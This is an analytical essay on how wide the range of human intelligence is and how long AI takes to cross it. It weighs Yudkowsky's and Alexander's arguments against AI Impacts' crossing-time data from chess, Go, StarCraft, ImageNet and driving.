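# "Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse": how wide is the range of human intelligence, and how fast does AI cross it?

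## The question: is the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein small or large?

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call a takeoff fast, or hard, if it lasts days to months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. Part of the dispute over its speed is about how much people differ in ability, because AI has to cross the span from the weakest performers to the best person alive before it can outdo everyone. That span is the human range, and the crossing time is the number of years between the first AI at the bottom of the range and the first AI above the top.

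In August 2017 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander contrasted two views of the range of human intelligence in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is tiny, so AI might cross it almost at once. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, had found that AI took decades to cross the human range in games such as chess.

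The size of the gap affects how much warning people would get. Alexander had made this point a year earlier in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). If fifty years separate AI of average human ability from AI on Einstein's level, people can work alongside the machines as equals, test and reprogram them, and build institutions around them. If the gap is one year, they will mostly have to rely on whatever they prepared beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point about governments and courts, which would have to settle large questions far faster than they normally do. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the breadth of the range determines how long people have between AI good enough to matter economically and AI good enough to threaten human survival. "Determines" is too strong, since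 the pace of progress matters as much as the breadth, and nobody knows that the dangerous level lies exactly at the top of the human range. But safety methods that work by trial and correction do depend on having such an interval.

### Yudkowsky's two diagrams

The argument draws on two diagrams from Yudkowsky's lectures, which appear in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). The first is a horizontal line with the village idiot at the left end and Einstein at the right. It shows intelligence as people see it in everyday life, where they deal only with other people. The second puts the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the last two at almost the same point, and the line continues to the right, beyond any human.

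At the Singularity Summit of 2006, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, looked at the second drawing and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he placed minds like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, on the right of the line. He admitted in the essay that his examples of such minds came from science fiction, and that arguing from fiction is a fallacy.

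Yudkowsky argues from anatomy that the idiot belongs next to Einstein. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". He says the distance between them is tiny "in the space of brain designs", and that a chimp could not tell them apart. In another essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he argues that members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ too much from one another, so all of humanity fits into a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. But a mouse also has versions of those three brain structures, so sharing them is weak evidence that two brains are close in design. The differences in design between mouse and human brains must be finer than a list of parts can show, and Yudkowsky offers no way to measure them.

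The case that the scale of intelligence extends far beyond Einstein is stronger. Yudkowsky wrote that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over shares of the meat, and that it is amazing Einstein got one to do physics. A person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky later pointed out that neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second and that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. He reckoned that thought could physically run at least a million times faster, so a year of thinking could take 31 seconds.

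### Two claims that readers draw from the picture

Readers have taken two claims from the second diagram:

- (a) There is vast room above Einstein.
- (b) AI will pass from village idiot to Einstein in very little time.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay supports (a), but it cannot by itself support (b) because it gives no dates or rate of progress. He did not always separate the two claims. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that AI might make "an apparently sharp jump in intelligence" purely because people mistake the idiot and Einstein for the two ends of the scale. Years later he conceded that he had misjudged how long AI would take to get from one to the other.

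A made-up example shows that (b) does not follow from (a). Suppose that on some agreed scale the village idiot scores 90, Einstein 100, and the best possible mind a million. Claim (a) is clearly true, but if AI gains a quarter of a point a year, it still needs forty years to get from the idiot to Einstein. If the best possible mind instead scores 101 and AI gains ten points a week, claim (a) is false, but AI crosses the gap in a week.

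To reach (b), one has to look at the distance from nothing up to the village idiot. If AI took sixty years to cover that distance, and the human range is a hundredth as long, then at a steady pace AI would cross the human range in about seven months. The room above Einstein doesn't affect this calculation, so Grace's page, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, compares the human range only with the space below it.

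### From width to time

The inference to (b) is a division:

crossing time = width of the human range / rate of progress

To estimate how many years AI would take to cross the human range, a forecaster has to measure the width of the range in some unit of ability and AI's progress in the same unit per year. Chess has such a unit, the Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. If the human range were 2,000 points wide and programs gained 50 points a year, the crossing would take forty years. General intelligence has no such unit. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related point about forecasts of exponential growth, that nobody can plot intelligence against time unless intelligences fall into a linear order. Even a linear order would not be enough to calculate the crossing time, because it would show that Einstein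 is ahead of the village idiot but not by how much.

Yudkowsky measures the gap by distance in brain design, which does not help much here because nobody knows how fast AI research moves through the space of brain designs, or whether it moves through that space at all. AI Impacts proposes separating performance, meaning how well a mind does on tasks, from development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that does that well. Its page notes that arguments for a narrow range sometimes move from the first to the second. They reason that the idiot and Einstein are close together, so little work separates them, so AI will quickly get from one to the other. The claim that little work separates them needs its own evidence, because a small gain in performance can take more work than a large one.

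Bostrom has an equation for the bottom half of the fraction, which Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his book:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Putting this into the first formula gives

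crossing time = width × recalcitrance / optimization power

if both stay constant across the range. If they vary, the forecaster has to add up recalcitrance divided by optimization power over each small step from village idiot to Einstein. A narrow range can therefore take a long time to cross if the steps inside it are hard ones, and AI could run through a wide range quickly if the effort behind it grew fast enough.

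Most arguments for a fast takeoff concern the rate of progress. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* bases its case on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and not on the width of the human range. He uses computer chips as an example. Human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, have doubled the speed of computers about every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the next 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not take this as a numerical forecast, only as a sign that progress should speed up a good deal once machines do the research.

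He also considers the objection that, in chess, exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo rating. The same progress looks explosive when measured in calculations but steady when measured in rating points, so estimating how long AI takes to cross the human range requires measuring the width of the range and the rate of progress in the same unit.

### What Alexander believed in 2016

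The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives an example that changes the width of the human range but keeps the rate of AI progress fixed. Alexander invents a scale on which a chimp scores 30, the village idiot 60, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200, and assumes computers gain two points a year. He then objects that evolution suggests different spacing, and moves chimps to 60, the idiot to 90, the average human to 98 and Einstein to 100.

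| Step | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chimp to village idiot | 30 points, 15 years | 30 points, 15 years |
| Village idiot to average human | 40 points, 20 years | 8 points, 4 years |
| Average human to Einstein | 100 points, 50 years | 2 points, 1 year |

Alexander calls the first schedule a slow takeoff and the second a moderate one, a middle category that Bostrom also uses for takeoffs lasting months or years. He prefers the second because evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, about five million to get from chimps to humans, and no time to get from the average human to Einstein, who was a product of random variation. The second scale follows this reasoning only loosely. It puts rats at 30, which makes the step from rat to chimp the same size as the step from chimp to village idiot, though by Alexander's figures the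 first step took evolution ten times as long. Evolutionary time is also a doubtful guide to engineering time, because what took natural selection a long time may not be hard for programmers.

The FAQ gives other causes for a fast takeoff, one of days or weeks, including self-improvement and moving a program to a computer two hundred times more powerful. So even when Alexander accepted that the range of human intelligence is narrow, he did not base the fastest scenario on that alone.

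Alexander's real-world example was the board game Go. In 1997 the best program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old child who had given it a head start of eleven stones. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles, by four games to one. By Alexander's count, programs took roughly twenty years to go from losing to children to beating everyone, and six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating the champion. The six months made the example striking, but they cover only the stretch from professional to champion, at the top of the human range. The twenty years are a closer estimate of how long AI took to cross the whole range.

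### The puzzle

The 2017 post opens with Yudkowsky's warning against picturing AI progress as a series of equal steps, with AI reaching the level of a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, an average Joe in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. As Alexander summarizes the argument, the step from mouse to chimp is immense and the step from Joe to Einstein trivial on any objective measure, including evolutionary work, number of neurons, brain structure and performance on tasks. So for all anyone knows, AI could reach Joe's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

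If AI takes ten years to go from mouse to chimp and keeps the same pace, it will go from Joe to Einstein in one day only if that distance is about 1/3,650 of the distance from mouse to chimp. If the distance is 1/100, the crossing takes five weeks, and if it is 1/10, the crossing takes a year, as it does on the FAQ's second scale. "Trivial in comparison" could describe any of these gaps, but they require very different preparations.

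Alexander had found the argument "really convincing" and thought that the data supported it. He changed his mind after seeing Grace's evidence that chess programs had taken about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, and that Go programs had also improved fairly gradually before AlphaGo. He now wrote that in field after field, computers had taken decades to go from mediocre to genius. Task performance was one of the measures on which the gap from Joe to Einstein was supposed to be trivial, and the one for which there was data.

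If the human range were narrow and AI crossed it slowly only because research was slow, AI should have taken even longer to reach that range. Suppose an ordinary person is a hundred times further from zero intelligence than from Einstein. If AI took fifty years to get from the ordinary person to Einstein, it should have taken five thousand to reach the ordinary person. Alexander remarked that fifty years was about the whole time computers had existed. Chess programs reached the level of the worst human players almost as soon as there were machines to run them on, and spent nearly all of their history since then within the human range.

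Grace and AI Impacts agree that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals, but AI Impacts still finds that the range of human performance is large relative to the range below it. Most of its evidence comes from board games, and it acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently. Alexander thought the common-sense argument and the machines' track record both had a point, and in his post he tries to explain how such similar brains could differ so much in chess ability.

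## How long AI took to cross the human range in games and image tasks

The page that changed Alexander's mind covered five tasks. For chess, AI Impacts put the human range at 800 Elo points for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and used a chart showing that programs took about forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800. The chart seems to date from before 1993, so its last few years were a forecast, which turned out about right. Go programs covered most of the human range in around 25 years. In checkers, a 1952 program could challenge a respectable amateur, and in 1994 the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history. AI Impacts did not know how programs had progressed in between.

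Chess, Go and checkers were the only tasks for which AI's crossing of the human range could be even roughly dated. In the television quiz Jeopardy, AI took two or three years to go from the lower champion level to beating the champion Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts had no data on ordinary players and guessed from the other games that crossing the whole range would have taken at least ten years. Robots were still at the clumsy end of the range for handling objects. The roboticist Aaron Dollar estimated that in twenty years they had covered less than one percent of the distance to human level at grasping.

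### The fuller case studies

AI Impacts later published pages on individual tasks, most of them in October 2020. The tasks include StarCraft, a video game of military strategy, and ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition.

| Task | First attempt | Bottom of the human range | Top of the human range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
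| English draughts (checkers) | 1951 | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years |
| Go | 1968 | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 years (AI Impacts gives 21) |
| ImageNet | 1998 | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

Several of these dates are uncertain. The 1956 start date in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) rests partly on a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw Arthur Samuel's program play. The end date is 1994, when Chinook took the world title without ever beating the champion, Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with cancer after six drawn games. For early Go programs, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) had to rely on informed guesses, some of them by the programmer David Fotland, who warned that the programs seldom entered human tournaments and so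 had no ratings.

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) bases its start date on private conversations with people who write bots for the game. Its end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The win shows that AlphaStar could play at a high professional level, but not that it was better than the best human. These uncertainties matter little for judging whether a crossing took decades or months, because an error of five years would still leave a forty-year crossing decades long.

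Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye, from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates it gives, 1996 and late 2016, are twenty years apart. The 1996 program was already better than ophthalmologists at catching diseased eyes (88% against an average of 82%), though worse at correctly clearing healthy ones (84% against 95%). The case therefore shows only how long AI spent near the top of the human range, not how long it took to get from the level of an untrained person to that of an expert.

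The table also shows how long AI spent below the human range and how long it spent inside it, which is the comparison that matters for Yudkowsky's diagram. StarCraft programs, like chess programs, started at about beginner level and then took decades to reach the top. Image recognition is the only case in the table that resembles Yudkowsky's diagram. If the count starts from LeNet, a 1998 image-recognition network, programs spent 14 years below the level of an untrained person and only three years passing through the human range.

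### The chess calculation

Chess has the best data. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated 800 and ends with Rybka 1.2, rated 2,902 in 2006. The highest human rating at the time was Garry Kasparov's 2,851.

(2,902 − 800) / 49 years ≈ 43 points a year

The human range in chess is wide when measured by Elo ratings. The gap of 2,051 points between Kasparov and a beginner implies odds of more than 100,000 to 1. Programs kept improving at roughly the same pace after they passed the best humans. The best program had 3,558 points in July 2020, a gain of about 47 a year since Rybka. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The biggest, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress and came partly from new hardware.

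Many people would end the crossing in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and *Historic trends in chess AI* itself says chess programs became superhuman then. By that date, the crossing took 40 years. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, rated the best machine of 1997 at just over 2,700, which makes the pace at least 47 points a year. The argument for 2006 is that Deep Blue won its six-game match by only one point, which does not prove that it was the stronger player overall. The 2006 date is also uncertain, because the Swedish association rated Rybka by having programs play each other, and a point on its list may not equal a point on the human list.

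The start of the crossing is less certain than the end. The 800 points for 1957 come from a chart by Moravec, for which AI Impacts could find no source. The other chart it found, also unsourced, puts a machine at over 1,000 points around 1950, several years before the first complete chess program. A firmer early figure comes from MacHack, a program that Richard Greenblatt, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, entered in human tournaments in 1967. According to ChessBase, a chess software company, Greenblatt recalled that it had an official American rating of 1523. That is the level of a club player, so programs had entered the human range by then. Even ignoring the earlier figures, they spent at least 30 years in that range before Deep Blue's win, or 39 before Rybka. The crossing was therefore slow even if the 49-year figure is wrong by a decade or more.

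### How good is a human at ImageNet?

The three-year figure for ImageNet depends on who represents the bottom and top of the human range. Researchers score the task by top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses at what a picture shows matches the label. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), staff and a few friends tried the task. These five untrained people scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The best program of 2010 had scored about 72%. AI Impacts dated the start of the crossing to 2012, when the neural network AlexNet reached almost 85%.

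Measuring from the weakest of the five people instead of the median would move the start date back only to 2011, when the winning program had a 26% error rate according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project inspired by an AI Impacts prompt. The top of the range is more of a problem, because it is a single trained annotator with little practice. The annotator made errors on 5.1% of the pictures, and a program beat that in 2015 with a 4.5% error rate. The annotator had practised on 500 pictures, which at about a minute each is little more than eight hours, whereas a chess champion has practised for most of a lifetime. Some of the difference between three years and 49 must come from setting the top of the range this low.

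*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) casts doubt on the annotator's defeat. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, with a 400-page guide to the categories and a dog-show judge's help on the harder breeds. The team also allowed one guess per picture instead of five, and accepted any label that fitted the picture. Five guesses make some pictures trivial, since ImageNet has, for example, exactly five kinds of turtle and a player can name them all.

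On this measure all five people beat the programs of early 2015, by 3 to 9 percentage points. The best person scored 97.3% and the best program of 2020 scored 95.5%. Shankar and colleagues describe the two as on par, although one of their own statistical tests found a significant difference. On a new set of pictures, which other researchers had collected in the same way, the same program scored 89.6% and the same person scored 96.5%. So AI matched well-trained humans in 2020 at the earliest, and on the new pictures it still had not. Counting from 2012, the crossing took at least eight years. This figure is rough because the 2012 and 2020 results were scored under different rules, but it suggests that AI Impacts' estimate of three years is less than half the real time. Eight years is still much less than programs needed in chess.

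### Tasks that never get a graph

This evidence comes from a small, non-random set of tasks. In the comments on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Kaj Sotala noted that "computer" used to be a job title. Machines overtook the people who did that arithmetic so quickly that there is no chart of calculators slowly approaching the best human, and AI Impacts had not investigated arithmetic. If people only plot tasks on which machines and humans are close for a long time, the plots will show long crossings whether or not these are typical. Sotala also listed checkers among the tasks that computers had taken over without anyone noticing, but checkers is a poor example because the crossing took nearly forty years.

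A commenter, Eponymous, replied that selection explains why humans and AI are at about the same level on the tasks people choose to compare, but not why AI takes so long to cross the human range on those tasks. The slow crossing still suggests that the range is wide relative to the pace of AI development. Another commenter, Luminous Pretense, answered that the two questions are connected, because at any given moment AI is more likely to be inside a wide range than a narrow one.

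Luminous Pretense is right, and the effect can be large. Suppose that AI takes forty years to cross the human range on half of all tasks and one year on the other half, and that the crossings begin at random dates. At a random moment, 40 of every 41 tasks on which humans and machines seem well matched will be slow ones. The average crossing time for those 41 tasks will be about 39 years, while the average for all tasks is 20.5 years.

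This objection is weaker for chess than for most tasks. Grace (2013) advised in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* giving more weight to problems that researchers singled out early than to those they picked after seeing some progress. Claude Shannon published a paper in 1950 on programming a computer to play chess, before any program could play a full game, so he could not have chosen chess because AI was slow to cross the human range. Selection may still have helped keep chess famous. As the commenter D.O. observed, few people would have followed the contest between humans and machines for long if the machines had been hopeless or unbeatable from the start.

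So the games are good evidence that some human ranges are wide, but there are too few of them to be good evidence of how many are. The sample has hardly grown since. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of the case studies last edited in October 2022, lists no new task. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* adds limit hold'em, a form of poker, in which programs took 18 years to go from better than average in 1997 to unbeatable in 2015. That extends the pattern from board games to a game with hidden cards and bluffing, but not beyond games. Programmers tested their poker bots almost entirely against professionals, so nobody knows when the bots passed a beginner.

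### Did human advice hold the programs back?

The commenter D.O. offered another explanation for the slow crossing in chess. Programmers wrote engines to evaluate positions by what good human players look for, such as extra pieces and open lines for the bishops, and an engine that evaluates positions as people do may end up playing at about their level. Another commenter, tjohnson314, added that grandmasters had tuned the engines' settings by hand, and that AlphaGo began by learning to predict human experts' moves.

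This may account for some of the time. A later version of AlphaGo learned only from games against itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the top-ranked human a few months earlier. But for most of the history of computer chess, programs improved mainly by searching further, not by thinking more like people. Moravec counted a ten-millionfold increase between the 1950s and 1997 in the number of move sequences machines could explore, and a commenter, Kurt Dietrich, recalled that in the early days brute-force programs easily beat those that relied on rules of thumb. If human advice had kept the engines near human level, we would expect their ratings to have stalled there, but they rose steadily.

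### Years are a measure of hardware too

The steady improvement of chess programs depended on increasingly fast computers. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) traced chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that they gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go. Differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

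These figures allow a rough estimate of how the crossing time depends on growth in computing power. The 2,051 points from a beginner to Kasparov correspond to about eight and a half tenfold increases in computing power. At 38% growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about seven years, so chess programs would have taken about sixty years to cross the range through better hardware alone. The computing power behind Go programs grew by 95% a year, and at that rate chess programs would have crossed the same range in 29 years, about half the time.

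The figure of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power probably overstates the effect of hardware, because algorithms were improving over the same years. When Thompson and colleagues compared changes in computing power with changes in chess rating, instead of the overall levels, a tenfold increase was associated with only 93 points, and the link was weak. Grace had estimated in 2013, from very noisy data, that hardware was responsible for about half of the progress.

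Better algorithms could also have shortened the crossing. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran Stockfish 8, a modern chess engine, with its search limited to what older machines could have managed. It reached Kasparov's level at the speed of an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, three years before IBM's supercomputer beat him. The 49 years reflect how long people took to find good algorithms and build fast machines, as well as how far apart beginners and champions are.

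DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess entirely by playing against itself, and passed the best humans within hours. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* does not count this as a fast crossing, because the first systems to play like a weak human came decades earlier, but it concedes that the hours may be more relevant to forecasting how quickly a powerful new system would overtake people. The research field took decades to get from one end of the human range to the other, while one trained system took hours once the research was done. A government estimating how much warning it will get should look at the decades if it expects a series of gradually improving products, and at the hours if it is worried about a single training run that starts from a new method.

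AI Impacts makes a similar concession about recursive self-improvement in an unfinished note on its page about the range of human intelligence. If AI did its own research, past crossing times would be less useful for forecasting, but AI Impacts says the size of the human range relative to the range of intelligence below it would still be informative.

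## Why the human range might be wide

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander considers four explanations for why people with nearly identical brains differ so much in ability. He has doubts about all of them, including the one he favours.

### Harmful mutations

He starts with Grace's explanation. Children are born with new mutations, some of which are harmful. Natural selection removes the harmful ones slowly, so everyone carries some, called their mutational load. If many of these mutations slightly impair the brain, people will differ in ability because they carry different numbers of them.

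A made-up example shows why Grace thinks this variation has little to do with AI. Suppose each generation adds one harmful mutation per person, and selection removes 1% of the accumulated mutations. The average settles at 100 per person, because selection then removes one mutation for each one added. By chance, most people will carry between 80 and 120. This calculation doesn't depend on how hard it was for evolution to produce the brain, or how hard it would be for an engineer to build a better one.

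Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, suggests that the smartest people may be "better instantiations of the same design". She compares people to a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to repair, whereas designing a rocket car took two centuries. The resemblance between the cars therefore doesn't mean that one built from scratch will soon match the fastest once it reaches two miles an hour. Grace adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed dead brains long ago and did not quickly reach the level of living ones.

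A commenter asked whether computers might also improve quickly by becoming better copies of a design they already had. Grace replied that the best AI at any time is the best that anyone has managed to design, so it would be strange for developers to have a good design but only broken copies of it. That is true of finished systems but not of systems in training. AlphaZero's play improved within hours while its design stayed the same, so Grace's argument does not rule out a rapid rise within a single training run.

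Grace allows that human variation would be informative in one case, if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing the next improvement. AI Impacts lists other findings that would help. For example, if people became much smarter when their brains used more energy, that would suggest scaling up an AI system brings large gains.

Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutational load, but he thought this one left too much unexplained. He thought the difference between a mouse and an average person must still be immeasurably greater than the difference between an average person and Einstein. Grace's argument undermines the inference that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. It does not settle how much of the whole intelligence scale humans span, because that depends on how far an undamaged human brain is above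 the brains of other animals.

### A calculator built in Minecraft

Perhaps the worst human chess players are about as bad as anyone could be. Alexander points out that somebody who gets checkmated on the second move can't be using much of the brain's power. The brain can work out the path of a flying ball in milliseconds, but most people struggle with mental arithmetic.

He imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things with blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one in the game. The calculator manages only a couple of operations a second, however fast the computer is. A brain that evolved for swinging through trees may play chess in the same roundabout way. Good players would then be able to use more of the brain's real power for chess. That would fit chess masters' reports that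 they simply see patterns on the board.

A commenter, cnq7, argued that expertise can be explained by layers of chunking, without any special hardware in the brain. Experts group details into chunks, then group those chunks into larger ones, and each layer multiplies how much they can take in. A newborn, whose brain is no slower than an adult's, fails a visual puzzle because it cannot yet see a circle as a circle. On this view, Einstein was a few layers of chunking ahead of everyone else.

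If the Minecraft theory is right, the human range should be wide for tasks new to the species, such as chess, and narrow for tasks the brain evolved to do. Alexander thought driving refuted this. Drivers recognise objects and steer around them, about as natural a task as he could think of, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

I don't think driving refutes the theory, because Alexander's examples of bad drivers are a drunk person and an untrained child. A drunk driver has the same brain as a sober one, and the child lacks practice. Drivers can differ widely in safety even if alert, trained adults are all about equally good at driving. Image recognition is some evidence for the theory, because seeing is an old ability and AI crossed the human range on ImageNet far faster than in chess.

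### Driving and uneven abilities

Alexander also considers the possibility that AI is rarely at human level on any particular skill. It may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average happens to fall within the human range. He thought self-driving cars already had faster reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. In chess, people still played some parts of the game better than computers long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

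Driverless cars have since improved greatly, but their performance is still uneven. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the robotaxi company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo counts 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. But on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways, after three drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt. The state had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company's corrections had not solved the problem.

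In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's safety record for 2021 to 2024, using federal crash reports and the company's own mileage figures. They found that the injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate, close to the company's figure. The rate of all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower, with a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, on a small sample.

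Waymo's cars have far fewer injuries per mile than the average driver. Whether they are safer than the best driver is unknown, because the human figures include people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that remote staff help the cars when they get into difficulty, so the safety record isn't due to the software alone. The cars have also been worse than a competent adult at noticing that a road is closed. Alexander's guess about where the cars would be strong and weak has held up well.

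He objected that this explanation seemed to rely on too much of a coincidence, because a mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills would so often have to average out to something within the human range. The way people choose tasks for comparison accounts for a good part of that coincidence. The commenter alexsloat pointed out that nobody pits humans against computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters.

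### Zoological IQ and the choice of scale

The explanation Alexander liked best builds on mutational load. Humans may be so far above other animals that a person can be much less intelligent than Einstein and still much more intelligent than a chimp. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average Joe 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to get from nothing to the chimp's level, he writes, it could need fifty more to pass Einstein. His estimate is about right, since the remaining 180 points would take 45 years at four points a year.

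But this assumes that AI gains a constant number of points each year. It might instead double its score at regular intervals. The table shows how long the later steps would take under each assumption if AI takes five years to go from mouse to chimp.

| Step | Points gained | Time at 2 points a year | Time at one doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimp | 10 | 5 years | 5 years |
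| Chimp to village idiot | 30 | 15 years | 6.6 years |
| Village idiot to Joe | 50 | 25 years | 5 years |
| Joe to Einstein | 100 | 50 years | 5 years |

AI crosses the human range in 75 years if it gains the same number of points each year, but in 10 years if its score doubles at a constant interval. Both estimates use the same scores, so even perfect measurements of them would not tell a forecaster which estimate is right. Even 10 years is long by Yudkowsky's standards, but the crossing takes that long because Alexander gave the village idiot a quarter of Einstein's score. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, he had given the idiot nine tenths of it.

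The closest real measure to a Zoological IQ that Alexander could find is the encephalization quotient, which is brain size relative to what is expected for an animal of that body size. Mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from chimp to human is two and a half times the step from mouse to chimp if measured by subtraction (5 units against 2), but smaller if measured by division (a factor of three against a factor of five). An AI that went from mouse to chimp in five years would need another 12.5 years to reach humans if its score kept rising by the same number of units each year, but only 3.4 years if it kept multiplying by the same factor. Alexander did not know which method to use. Neither would give the width of the human range, because all humans share one score.

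To compare people, Alexander used brain volume. In a sample of 46 European-American men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimps have 275 to 500, so the smallest human brain in the sample is 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than a chimp's. The human spread is only 58% to 82% of that gap, though Alexander calls the two about the same. They differ more as ratios, since the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, while the smallest is 2.1 to 3.8 times the size of a chimp's.

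On the other side, he fairly points out that the comparison should adjust somewhat in chimps' favor for their smaller bodies, and that most mutations that harm the brain probably make it less efficient without shrinking it. If so, brain volume would understate how much people differ in intelligence. It is also a weak proxy, as he acknowledges.

Alexander admitted that his main objection to so wide a human range was a feeling that it couldn't possibly be true. To weaken that feeling, he pointed out that two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do, and suggested that humans might be to brainpower what whales are to size. But the whale comparison holds only if you subtract the weights rather than divide them. An elephant weighs more than a billion billion times as much as a bacterium, while one blue whale weighs at most a few times as much as another.

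### Measurements of people

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed widely used intelligence tests, tried to measure the range directly in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). According to a review by Stephenson (1936), Wechsler went through about ninety sets of measurements and, for each, divided the score of the 999th person in every thousand by that of the 2nd. The ratio was 1.04 for body temperature, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning task. Most of the ratios were below three, and Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they suppose.

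Stephenson agreed about bodies but not about minds. On an entrance test at University College London, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He thought the gap would keep growing with more time and questions, because the slowest candidates hardly ever finished a question. The ratio depends on what the tester counts. Wechsler's figure of 2.30 for IQ has a similar problem, since a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with 70. Wechsler's method also excludes the top person in every thousand, and therefore Einstein.

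Differences in what people produce are larger. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. AI Impacts cites this as evidence for a wide range. It also cites one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people were already well above the population average. But AI Impacts warns that learning and non-cognitive skills may account for much of the difference.

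Wechsler and Shockley could both be right, because a narrow range in each ability can produce a wide range in results. Suppose that a scientist's output is the product of three abilities, and that the best person is 2.5 times as good as the worst at each. Someone who is best at all three will produce nearly 16 times as much (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5) as someone who is worst at all three.

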